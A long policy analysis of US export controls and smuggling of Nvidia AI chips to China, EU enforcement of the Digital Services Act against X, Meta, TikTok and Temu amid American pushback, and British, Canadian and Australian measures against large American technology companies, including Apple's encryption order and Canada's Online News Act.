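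Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing did not want its companies to depend on American technology again and approved the first small deliveries only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping H200s (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved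 AI chips to China*, 2026).

Sending the chips to Hong Kong may satisfy both governments' conditions. Washington still refuses chips by default for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, while Beijing wants most of the chips kept off the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it is not part of the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 could be too high. Kress said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, the price in one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, that is about 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia sold the rest earlier or Reuters's sources overstated the number. If the sources were right, the chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought into China up to 2025. They would also equal about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei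 to produce in 2026.

If China doesn't want to buy H200s, it gets less computing power, as the 2022 rules intended, but Washington can no longer offer H200 sales as a concession in trade talks. China still wants some Nvidia chips, since the most sought-after smuggled ones are Blackwells, a newer generation that the January rule does not allow.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent the chips it could not buy. A data centre in Malaysia could import them legally and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because renting them was mostly legal.

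The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s, while a large AI data centre has tens of thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several connected sites, because the rule adds these together.

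The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' own data centres in these countries are exempt if the suppliers report the shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau is also putting pressure on governments, warning that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or downgrade their status under the export rules.

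The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. This exemption may be hard to enforce, because ByteDance runs some of the world's biggest recommender systems and the same chips can also train a language model. A company renting out chips would need to know what its customer is running, which is harder to check than who the customer is.

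The rule has been in force for just over two weeks, so nobody can measure its effect yet. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier rental deals, because the bureau makes what the firm calls "contestable assertions" about whether some of them were legal.

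### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers rely on the cases that come to light. Epoch AI separately estimated how many chips leave the legal supply chain and how many are on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should be included in both estimates.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the cases of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025 that appear in indictments and investigative journalism. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then guessed that they represent 25% of all smuggling, with a likely range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect roughly a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The simulation's middle result is much lower, about 530,000, because it also allows for false allegations and for chips that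 never reached China.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the listed total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

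The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an amount for buyers who bypass dealers. Journalists found more than 70 dealers in 2024, and the assumed range for that year is 38 to 150. The assumed sales of a typical dealer range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an even wider range than the first estimate.

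Epoch AI then combined the two into a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says that the known cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of the computing power China got legally or made itself, which implies a total of about 1.2 million from those sources. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, so that stock must be around 22 million.

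| Estimate | Smuggled | China's total | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 8% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% |

The last column matters most for judging the controls, though it is calculated from rounded figures. Even if smugglers brought in five times as much as the lowest estimate, China would still have had only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power.

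Two earlier estimates roughly agree with Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

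Customs data offer a better check. Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's smuggling report, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Smugglers have a strong reason to misreport these shipments in Malaysia but little reason to do so in China, where the goods are legal. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each records goods in transit, but rarely by a factor of six. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or half that at the highest black-market prices. That is well within Epoch AI's range for a single route.

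Searches of public records turn up far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought 56 restricted chips in a recent seven-month period. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its findings are evidence of who is buying but not of the total volume.

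### Prosecutions, seizures and the Senate hearing

American prosecutors have charged eleven people in four cases since November 2025, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), an article on a small news site that draws on Justice Department releases. The cases involve about $974 million of chips and servers, and the accused could face up to 20 years in prison. All four follow a similar pattern of front companies, false paperwork and a stop in South-East Asia. In the largest, the Supermicro case, prosecutors say at least $510 million of hardware reached China. The smallest involved 400 older chips with the combined computing power of about 126 H100s.

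Other governments have begun to help enforce the American rules. Under American pressure, Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, and its customs officers have since made at least two large seizures. In June 2026 they stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the price in Singapore dollars). In October they intercepted another $12.2 million worth of servers (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Singapore has charged three people over servers worth $390 million. So the American rules have changed what foreign officials do, though the two Malaysian seizures together are worth less than 1% of the gap in the trade data.

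For years Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that its best chips were not reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The hearing followed a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when it would not let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025 (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

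Huang said that Nvidia follows the rules but can't control where its chips go after it sells them to server makers, who resell them to data centres and cloud companies. This is partly true, since Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final buyer. But a site visit was enough to raise suspicion about one of its biggest customers in the region, and Nvidia's general counsel cut that customer off with a single decision. With that much control over supply, Nvidia could have made more such visits.

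### What the shortage has done to Chinese AI

The price of smuggled chips is the clearest sign that the controls are having an effect. Chinese buyers pay perhaps one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, which they would not do if chips were easy to get. The controls work partly like a heavy tax on Chinese AI companies, with the extra money going to smugglers.

The export rules have also limited how much computing power China can put in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some of this gap would exist without the rules. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, because they had the money and the customers to justify buying it. But the rules stopped Chinese companies from closing that lead with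 legal purchases.

The chip shortage has hurt the quality of Chinese models less than might be expected. The best of them trail the leading American models by some months, despite using a fraction of the hardware. Training a model takes many chips, but only for a limited time, and a laboratory can use smuggled or rented ones. Of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, CNAS found that only two had used Chinese chips. In November 2026 researchers reported signs that banned Blackwell chips had been used for Chinese models (Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026)). These signs can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre elsewhere, but they suggest that Chinese laboratories still prefer American chips to Huawei's when they can get them.

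AI companies need computing power for every answer they give customers, so a chip shortage should hurt them more as the number of users grows. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A chip shortage could help explain this gap, and Reuters reports that demand for AI computing in China is growing. Other possible explanations include fierce price competition and customers who are less used to paying for software, and nobody seems to have separated their effects from those of a shortage.

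The controls have probably helped American companies most in chip sales outside China. Huawei cannot meet demand at home and has few AI chips left to export, so Nvidia faces little Chinese competition in other countries. Inside China, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion from the H20 restriction alone, and it has lost much of the market it once dominated to Chinese chips. The administration bases its case for selling the H200 on that loss. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

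### Too little money, or too little will

CNAS blames much of the smuggling on a lack of resources at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's total budget in 2025 was $191 million, and its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms since 2022, even as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new chip rules gave it more work. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, compared with an annual enforcement budget of about $55 million. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, an increase of 64%. CNAS thinks the extra money could pay for itself, because several known cases could each have led to fines of more than $200 million.

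Money would help find front companies, but it would not have prevented the largest changes in policy, which resulted from government decisions rather than weak enforcement. The administration abandoned the diffusion rule before anyone had tested whether the bureau could enforce it. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, when it wanted rare earths from China. It allowed the H200 in 2026 after months of lobbying by Huang. Renting chips abroad stayed largely legal for four years because no rule in force prohibited it. The bureau wrote one only in November 2026, four days after Huang resigned over the scandal.

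The bureau's limited capacity was also partly a choice. CNAS points out that, without a new law, the bureau could have required companies to report every export and resale of a controlled chip, and could have made licences depend on software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China. The H200 rule, which requires laboratory tests and lists of remote users, suggests that the bureau can supervise Nvidia closely when it wants to.

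Lack of will is a fair description only if the aim was to keep computing power from China. An administration that also wants rare earths, export revenue and worldwide use of American chips may be changing its mind about which aim matters most. Some senators suspect a worse motive. Huang confirmed at the hearing that Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. Trump also owns Nvidia shares worth millions of dollars, though the White House says that outside institutions manage them and denies any conflict of interest. The timing alone does not prove that the donation influenced the decision, and Trump announced the H200 policy after meeting Xi. The Senate committee wants to question Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee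 has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

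## The EU's Digital Services Act and the American response

The US government can give Nvidia orders because Nvidia is an American company. The European Union is in the opposite position with social media, because most of the large platforms that Europeans use belong to American companies, and the Trump administration has taken their side. The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has made platforms change labels, menus and records, but most of these changes apply only in Europe, and there is little evidence that the law has reduced harmful content. American pressure has not stopped enforcement, though it may have made the EU more cautious.

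### What the Act requires

The strictest rules have applied since August 2023 to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Act does not define illegal content, which it leaves to other EU laws and to each member state. It sets out what the platforms must do about such content and what they must reveal:

- *Removal procedures.* Anyone must be able to report illegal content easily. People whose posts a platform removes must get a reason and a way to appeal.
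- *Risk assessments.* Each year a platform must identify the serious risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal material or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them.
- *Advertising records.* A platform must keep a public, searchable record of the adverts it has shown, including who paid for them and whom they targeted.
- *Data for researchers.* Researchers who study these risks must have access to a platform's public data.

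The Act also bans deceptive design and entitles users to a feed that does not depend on a profile of them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, polices the largest platforms itself. National regulators help it gather evidence and advise it through a joint Board for Digital Services. After opening formal proceedings, the Commission may issue "preliminary findings", an accusation that the company can answer after reading the Commission's file. The Commission can end a case by making the company's promises legally binding, or it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (the GDPR's ceiling is 4%). Meta had sales of about $165 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be nearly $10 billion. A company can appeal to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg.

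### The case against X

The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). When it issued preliminary findings in July 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, replied that the Commission had offered X an "illegal secret deal" to escape a fine by quietly censoring speech, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2024). The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act.

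In January 2026, the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the Commission's 183-page decision, which the Commission had not published. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) examines the three breaches in detail.

The first breach concerned the blue checkmark. Twitter used to give it to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. After Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could buy one for $8 a month. X still called these accounts "verified", although its reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application. It also showed subscribers' replies more prominently than other people's. To find out what the checkmark meant, a user had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page.

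X's advertising records were also hard to use. A user had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period, so nobody could search by topic or discover an unfamiliar campaign. The search tool always made the user's browser check for a result 100 times, two seconds apart, so even an empty report took three minutes and 20 seconds. French researchers found that the records held only 58% of the adverts that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024.

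Finally, X restricted researchers' access to its data. It approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by May 2024, some only because the applicant worked outside the EU. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed.

The Commission addressed the decision to X's European subsidiary, the two American holding companies above it, and Musk himself. Under EU competition law, a company that owns all of another is presumed to control it unless it can show otherwise. The Commission borrowed this presumption and held all four jointly liable, so it can collect the whole fine from the subsidiary in Ireland. Judge Gomez had ruled out collecting from the local subsidiary in the Yahoo case. Including Musk also raises the maximum fine, which is 6% of turnover, because the companies he controls have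 a much larger combined turnover than X alone.

### What X changed

X's only visible change so far is small. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), it now calls its subscribers "Premium" instead of "verified". X explains the change on a help page, where it adds, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." It still sells the checkmark and still shows subscribers' replies more prominently. The new label is less misleading, but anyone who remembers what the checkmark used to mean could still misread it.

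X had promised its other changes but not yet made them when the Commission accepted its action plan in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the search tool for adverts, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect posts automatically. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of the audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

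It isn't clear whether X has paid. The decision let it pay or provide a financial guarantee until its appeals are over. Alaphilippe (2026), who runs the campaign group EU DisinfoLab, reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission would say only that X was "cooperating".

The appeals began in February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises eight arguments made by X.AI Holdings, the upper of the two holding companies. The three about ownership are that the Commission never formally told the company that the Act covered it, that a shareholder is not the "provider" of a platform, and that the competition-law idea does not apply here. The company also says that the Commission relied on evidence it had not disclosed, read all three duties too broadly, and fined the company for a period before it existed. If the judges accept only the ownership arguments,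 the fine on the Irish subsidiary could survive. The company does not ask the court to strike down the Act in any of the eight arguments.

### Temu, Meta and TikTok

The Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online shop, €200 million in May 2026 and accepted its action plan on 26 October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Temu has promised to assess the risk of illegal products on its site, using "reliable metrics", and to examine whether its recommendation software promotes them. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports a four-month deadline for an interim assessment, so it's too early to know whether Temu sells fewer illegal goods.

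Meta avoided a fine by agreeing to change how people report illegal content. The Commission found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram made reporting needlessly hard, and on 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises binding. According to the Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 and choose from categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta will also drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first. People who appeal against a removal will be able to explain why and attach up to three files.

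Meta has four months to do this. Stroebele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that the changes leave other problems unsolved, including wrongful account suspensions.

Three days later the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam adverts. According to the Commission, millions of these adverts had been viewed billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies such as checking advertisers' identities and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta can still respond to the accusation.

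In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that the design of TikTok's app was addictive, and in July it made a similar finding against Meta, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On 6 November the Commission added that TikTok's "For You" feed risks leading children and vulnerable users into a "rabbit hole" of harmful videos. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

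### Washington's response

President Trump called the fine on X censorship. On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine, the State Department announced entry bans on five people. Velliet (2026) names them in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French research institute Ifri. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The others worked for groups that campaign against disinformation and online hate: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of acting as "agents of the global censorship industrial complex".

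Breton had already left the Commission, so the entry ban could not affect his decisions, but it could still warn serving officials and the groups that help them. As Alaphilippe points out, the Commission relied partly on those groups' evidence to prove its case against X. A ban is much easier to enforce than a fine abroad because a state can refuse someone entry without a foreign court's cooperation.

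Velliet lists trade threats of tariffs, export controls and limits on access to the American market. The House Judiciary Committee has supplied much of the argument against the Act. As the Irish news site Gript summarises it, the committee claims that the Act lets the Commission impose a "global censorship regime" on American companies and internet users, a charge the administration shares.

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department asked the General Court for permission to intervene in support of X and Musk. The court's rules allow any state to intervene if it can show an interest in the result. The department's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) makes two main objections. The first is that the Commission is reaching "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The second concerns the "corporate veil", the principle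 that shareholders are not normally liable for their company's actions.

The territorial objection is weak for X itself, because X has a European subsidiary and serves users across the EU, but it is stronger for Musk and the American holding companies. By filing the request, the US government also accepted that judges in Luxembourg would settle the matter, when it could have denied that the court had authority over Americans.

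The Commission said the next day that it would defend the fine. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press). He said that the Commission was enforcing them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" and that the court would decide. He did not expect the dispute to affect talks on reducing the damage from American tariffs.

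### The free-speech objection

ADF International, the free-speech group supporting X's appeal, calls the Act a censorship law in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). Its lawyer Adina Portaru argues that social media platforms are today's public square, so a government with power over them has power over what people can say. In remarks reported by Brussels Signal (2026), she also questions whether the Commission's "enormous powers" fit with the rule of law. The Commission investigates a platform, decides whether it is guilty and sets the fine, and a judge is involved only on appeal.

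Critics also worry that cautious platforms will delete too much, because leaving up an illegal post risks a large fine while deleting a lawful one risks much less. If a platform applies the same rules everywhere, Americans lose lawful speech because of a European law. Musk accused the Commission of deliberately encouraging excessive deletion when he claimed there was a secret deal.

The Commission answers that the Act concerns procedures and transparency, and that it protects speech. In *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, it presented Meta's new appeal system as a way for users to exercise their rights, "especially their freedom of expression". Before the Act, users often had no right to a reason or an appeal when a platform deleted their posts.

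The Commission has the better argument on the X fine. None of the three breaches involved a post that X should have removed, and two were failures to let outsiders see what happens on the platform. X.AI Holdings itself argues that the Commission's reading of the ban on deceptive design conflicts with the Act's "objective of promoting free speech", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Act is a censorship law.

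The objection has more force against the duty to reduce risks. When the Commission tells TikTok to change a feed that shows "harmful" videos, many of which may be legal, it influences which lawful speech people see. The Commission would say that TikTok's feed already selects what people see and that children need protection from it. But the duty also covers disinformation, where people disagree much more about what counts as harm. The part of the X investigation that covers illegal content and information manipulation has been open since December 2023 without a decision.

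The Commission's secrecy has made its case harder to defend. Alaphilippe's group asked the Commission to publish its decision on X, and it refused, partly because publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". As a result, Europeans first read the decision when a committee that considered it censorship released it.

### Did enforcement slow, shrink or shift?

The Commission has continued to bring cases since the entry bans. These are the main public steps in its cases against the four companies.

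| Date | Company | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | X | Preliminary findings on all three breaches |
| October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Preliminary findings on researchers' access to data, and on Meta's reporting and appeal systems |
| December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Case on advertising records closed without a fine, after TikTok agreed to change them |
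| Early 2026 | X | Investigation into sexualised images made by Grok, X's chatbot |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
| April 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings on children under 13 |
| May 2026 | Temu | Fine of €200 million |
| July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
| July 2026 | X | Action plan accepted |
| October 2026 | Temu | Action plan accepted |
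| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings on the "For You" feed |
| November 2026 | Meta | Promises on reporting and appeals made binding |
| December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings on scam adverts |

Enforcement was slow before the bans and still is. The X fine came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings, as Slaughter and May noted at the time. The accusation about scam adverts came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. These are long delays for services that can change overnight, but nothing in the table suggests that American pressure lengthened them.

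The penalties may have become milder for American companies. In 2026 the Commission fined a Chinese-owned shop but accepted binding promises from Meta, and it approved X's plan against the Board's advice. However, it had also accepted promises from Chinese-owned TikTok on the same day it fined X. The choice between a fine and a binding promise seems to depend at least partly on whether a company offers to change. Still, X's €120 million fine is modest, since it would reach the ceiling of 6% of annual sales only for a company with sales of €2 billion.

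The clearest change is in subject matter. Most of the recent cases concern children, fraud and illegal goods, which American politicians also worry about, while the case on information manipulation at X remains undecided. Velliet recommends that Europe seek cooperation with Washington on minors and fraud. Political caution is one explanation for the change. Another is that the Commission started with breaches it considered "self-explanatory", and it is much harder to prove that a platform handles disinformation badly than that its search tool takes three minutes. Officials may also have thought that cases about children would win more public support, whatever Washington did.

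Velliet found clear European resistance by April 2026, but also initial signs that the American campaign was succeeding. The next test is the Commission's investigation into Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She asks what regulators could do about more disputed material if they cannot act on child abuse images, which are plainly illegal.

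### Effects on content, and outside the EU

The Grok case is also some of the best evidence on whether risk assessments work. Vergnolle found that X didn't mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose director Washington barred, that at least 23,000 such images were made with Grok. Meta did identify scam adverts as a risk in its first four reports, but the Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged throughout. Both companies produced the required reports, which apparently did little to protect users.

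These examples may make the Act look worse than it is, because the Commission publishes findings about failures, while platforms have little reason to announce problems they fixed after assessing them. A fair test would compare how much illegal content users in Europe and elsewhere saw before and after 2023. Researchers need platform data for that, and X was turning almost all of them away. Some have gone to court, including Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that won access in Germany to X's data for research on possible manipulation around the Hungarian elections.

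There is better evidence of changes to the services themselves. The most important change came from a private lawsuit. The campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in a Dutch court over the right to a feed without profiling, and Meta introduced a new interface for Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that Meta never gave the court a technical justification for its old design.

These changes did not reach users elsewhere. The new interface applied to the Netherlands, the binding promises on reporting cover users in the EU, and X still shows the word "verified" to people outside the European Economic Area. This also weakens the charge of global censorship, which assumes that platforms apply European rules to everyone.

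In August 2026, a month after the Commission found its design addictive, Meta agreed in a legal settlement to broad limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram in some American states. The Local (2026) reports that the Commission wanted Meta to offer similar commitments in Europe, and that Regnier said the next move was up to Meta.

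## Britain, Canada and Australia against large American companies

Most governments have neither a market as large as the European Union's nor anything like American power over advanced chips. Britain, Canada and Australia are rich but have only about 69, 41 and 28 million people. Since 2023 each has ordered large American technology companies to do something they disliked. Canada got money from Google but lost the news on Facebook and Instagram. Britain got weaker encryption for its own residents but no visible change abroad. Australia got companies to close millions of children's accounts, though most of the children still use the services.

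A company that receives such an order compares the cost of obeying with the cost of leaving, and considers whether other governments will copy the rule if it obeys. It can often remove only the feature or content that the rule covers and go on selling everything else in the country. This partial withdrawal usually costs much less than a complete exit, so the threat is credible. How much it hurts the government depends on what the government wanted. Canada wanted platforms to keep carrying news and pay for it, so withdrawal defeated the purpose. Withdrawal largely gave Britain what it wanted, which was the ability to read people's backups.

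### Britain's secret order to Apple

Many iPhone owners keep their photos, files and a backup of the phone in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple encrypts this data but normally holds the keys to most of it, so it can help customers who forget their passwords and hand over data when the law requires. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the data it stores. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting, extends end-to-end encryption to backups and most other iCloud data. Once a user turns it on, Apple cannot read this data even for a lawful request, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

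British law lets the government issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company may not reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice covering users anywhere in the world. Later that month Apple stopped letting people in Britain turn on ADP. *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (Fleishman 2026) describes a restriction on new users, while Martin writes that Apple withdrew the feature from British users entirely. Apple said at the time that existing users would eventually have to turn ADP off themselves. Apple could not do this for them because it did not have their keys.

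Removing an optional setting in Britain did Apple little harm compared with the alternatives. Building a way into everyone's backups would have damaged a product that Apple sells partly on privacy, and other governments would probably have asked for the same access. Leaving Britain would have meant giving up one of its larger markets.

The American government objected to the order too. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, spoke of a "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' encrypted data. Within weeks, according to the Financial Times, the British government issued a new order limited to British users. American pressure therefore seems to have narrowed the demand without ending it.

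British ministers would not confirm that they had given Apple a notice. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two other claimants filed a complaint in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It found no evidence that confirming this would damage national security, since "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026),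 but the government could still withdraw the notice or settle the case.

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had been helping the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". By that description, Apple has mostly complied. Martin reaches a similar conclusion, although the text of the notice is still secret. Apple can read the backups of anyone in Britain who sets up an iPhone today, and must hand them over if the authorities make a valid demand.

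It is harder to tell whether this has helped the police. Apple has not published how many people in Britain used ADP, and a careful criminal can store encrypted files somewhere else. But in 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply change services after learning that the authorities had access. If they were right, Britain gained some evidence that it would otherwise have lost. However, law-abiding users lost some protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's systems. People outside Britain could still turn on ADP on 21 November 2026, so the order weakened encryption at home but not abroad. American officials in the 1990s intended the reverse.

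### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required Google and Meta to pay Canadian news organisations for linking to their news. The government argued that the two companies took most of the advertising money that had once paid for journalism. The companies replied that links send readers to news sites for free. Both threatened to remove Canadian news, and Meta did so on Facebook and Instagram that summer.

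Google settled in November 2023. Under a five-year deal that expires in 2029, it pays C$100 million a year in exchange for an exemption from the Act's bargaining rules, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* by Howard Law (2026), who blogs about Canadian media policy. An independent body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money, and the first payments went out in 2025. Law thinks the case for the Act was strongest against Google because news publishers could not do without its search engine. Google also depended on the publishers, because people often use a search engine to find out what has just happened, and Google would have been noticeably worse without Canadian news.

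Facebook was not noticeably worse without news for most of its users. Reuters reported in August 2023, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, that the number of Canadians using Facebook each day and the time they spent on it had stayed roughly the same since the block began. Those figures covered only the first few weeks, but Meta kept the block for more than three years, which suggests that it did not find the block very damaging.

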